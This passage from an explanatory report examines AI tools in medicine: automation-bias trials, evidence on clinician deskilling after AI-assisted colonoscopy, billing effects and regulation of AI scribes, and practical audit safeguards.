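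| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists but not how often they are misled at work.

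Teaching clinicians about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians who received correct suggestions scored 84.9%, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Every physician had access to the AI, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

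Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their estimates overall and made time pressure less harmful. However, the experts showed a 7% rate of automation bias, in which they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced participants relied on it less.

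The online experiment covered only one task, but its findings suggest that a busy department could gain the most from AI and also suffer the most when the AI is wrong. An average accuracy figure would not show this, because the many small improvements would outweigh a few larger mistakes.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Clinicians who rely on a tool every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021, and 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three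 months after.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study was observational and that the earlier and later patients differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. Unrecorded differences could still explain the fall. The Polish researchers also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry find less. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change. The researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating in a reply published alongside *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

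A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

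The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance could fade once doctors work unaided again. The Norwegian trial may also have been too small to detect a moderate loss. Among its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after AI. In the Polish study, the estimated odds were 31% lower, with a range from 11% to 47% lower.

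The harm would depend on how often clinicians still work without the tool. In the earlier comparison, clinicians used the faster Tool B for 80% of 1,000 ill patients. If their unaided detection rate fell from 75% to 69%, they would miss 12 more of the 200 patients they saw without it, and Tool B would still be well ahead of Tool A. But if the software failed completely, they would miss 60 more patients per 1,000 than before they had the tool.

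### Who gets the saved minutes?

Clinicians can use saved time to rest or to talk longer with patients, or employers can fill it with more visits. In the study of five American health systems, clinicians with a scribe saw about half a patient more per week. A clinician with 32 scheduled hours saved about an hour of documentation a week, and if a visit lasts 30 minutes, the extra half visit would take up about 15 minutes of that. Work outside scheduled hours barely fell, and EHR logs cannot show whether the remaining time went to conversation, other tasks or a break.

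A University of California San Francisco (UCSF) study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat larger rise in visits when it compared physicians who adopted a scribe with those who did not. Adopters gained 0.80 visits a week, or 2.8%, according to UCSF. They also gained 1.81 relative value units, the units in which American insurers price medical work. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that gain as 5.8%. Extra visits would therefore explain only about half of the gain, and the rest came from billing more per visit. The researchers could not tell whether physicians did more for each patient or recorded the same work more fully. Insurers did not reject more claims.

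Estimates of the extra income vary widely. The five-system study's figure was $167 per clinician per month, and the San Francisco gain is worth about $254 at Medicare rates ($3,044 a year). One health system gained $1,004 in an October analysis by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which concluded that scribes and billing tools are raising healthcare costs, according to Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. An insurers' study estimated that AI-assisted coding, the translation of medical notes into billing codes, had added $942 million through 2025, according to Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*. That figure covers hospital billing software in general, and insurers have an interest in a high number. The companies that make the tools blame the billing system, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add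 billions in health costs*.

Higher bills may be justified. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that six health systems with scribes had shifted towards higher-paying visit codes between 2018 and 2024, and gave fuller documentation as the likely reason. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, one interviewee argued that doctors had previously billed too little. But scribes were not yet widespread for most of the 2018 to 2024 period, so they cannot explain the whole shift.

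Hospitals have a financial reason to buy AI scribes, separate from reducing doctors' fatigue. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, quotes a vendor's 2025 announcement that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". A hospital that buys a scribe for that reason may care more about what a note lets it bill than about whether the doctor goes home earlier.

*Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports on a debate at the HLTH conference in Las Vegas in November 2026. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who also works for the US health research agency ARPA-H, doubted that health systems would let doctors spend saved time on longer conversations. "What is the incentive for that?" he asked. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health expected AI to bring doctors closer to their patients but agreed that the payment system was an obstacle.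 She predicted two tiers of care, in which some patients pay extra for a doctor's time.

The measured increases only partly support Warraich. An extra half visit to one visit a week does not fill a schedule, and each extra visit goes to a patient who might otherwise have waited longer. But most of the studies cover the first year or two of use, before employers had much time to raise their targets. Few clinicians in the earlier American survey would support a higher patient load in return for AI efficiency, so raising targets could undo much of the goodwill clinicians feel toward scribes.

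### What the rules require

Rules on these tools generally rely on a clinician's review but don't specify how long it should take. Under NHS guidance from April 2025, clinicians in England are expected to check a scribe's output before relying on it. Under the same guidance, software that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, is likely to count as a medical device. If it does, the manufacturer must register it with the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

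Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, attribute the lighter regulation of AI scribes in the United States to vendors marketing them as administrative tools. They consider liability for a scribe's mistakes unresolved. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that hard-to-detect errors could lead to lawsuits as health systems use scribes more widely. If the doctor who signs the note bears that risk while the employer collects the extra revenue, the two have different views of how much checking is enough.

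A 2016 US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that software for urgent decisions usually fails this condition because clinicians don't have time for the review, and gave sepsis alerts as an example of software still regulated as a device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but it cannot remove the condition, which is part of the law.

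The condition concerns what the software lets clinicians do, whether or not they do it. A tool can display its reasons and sources to a doctor who has no time to open them. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could consult other sources, but wrong suggestions still lowered their scores.

### Tired doctors and incomplete notes

Comparing AI with a perfect clinician is unfair, because clinicians also make mistakes and leave things out. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which nurses never documented about half of the problems they discussed with patients. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, six of which had something missing. Of the notes that physicians had written by hand for those cases, 58% lacked the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were not critical to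 safety.

Burnout may also contribute to medical errors, according to a report on the UCLA scribe trial in the trade magazine 24x7, so a scribe that leaves a doctor less exhausted could prevent mistakes elsewhere in the day. No scribe trial has yet shown this, and measuring it would take far more patients than the trials have enrolled. The UCLA trial recorded one mild safety event, and its physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

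The reply is stronger for omissions than for invented facts. A doctor may forget to write down a symptom but is unlikely to record an examination that never happened. In the discharge study, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the draft deleted the statement, but the least experienced one left it in.

### Checks that cost little time

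Hospitals can audit a sample of notes instead of asking doctors to check everything twice. At UC Davis, filling in the rating form took a median of 38 seconds per note, so 20 notes would take about 13 minutes, not counting the time to read them. If 5.3% of drafts contain a dangerous error, a sample of 50 has a 93% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.947⁵⁰). Most of the UC Davis physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes the project asked for, so a hospital may have to set aside time for audits.

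Taylor and colleagues also suggest tracking how many notes doctors leave unedited. A rising share could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them, and the audit can show which. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that a doctor with 30 seconds to check a draft should start with the medicines, allergies and examination findings.

Some scribes link each statement in the note to the part of the transcript it came from. Topaz and colleagues give Amazon's HealthScribe as an example. The doctor can then check a dose in seconds without relying on memory. The links do not help the doctor find omissions, and they can mislead. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues studied, two scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A link to the original remark would have seemed to confirm the error.

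Warnings can help clinicians decide when to look harder. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. That gain is about half the drop that wrong suggestions caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. A green light on a wrong suggestion could make errors more likely, and the overall score does not show how often that happened.

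To protect clinicians' skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring their performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. This takes more time than the other safeguards, and patients may miss a benefit if the AI does find more disease. A colonoscopy unit could reduce that risk by assigning its most experienced doctors to the sessions without AI, since the Norwegian trial found that the software did not help experienced doctors find more polyps.
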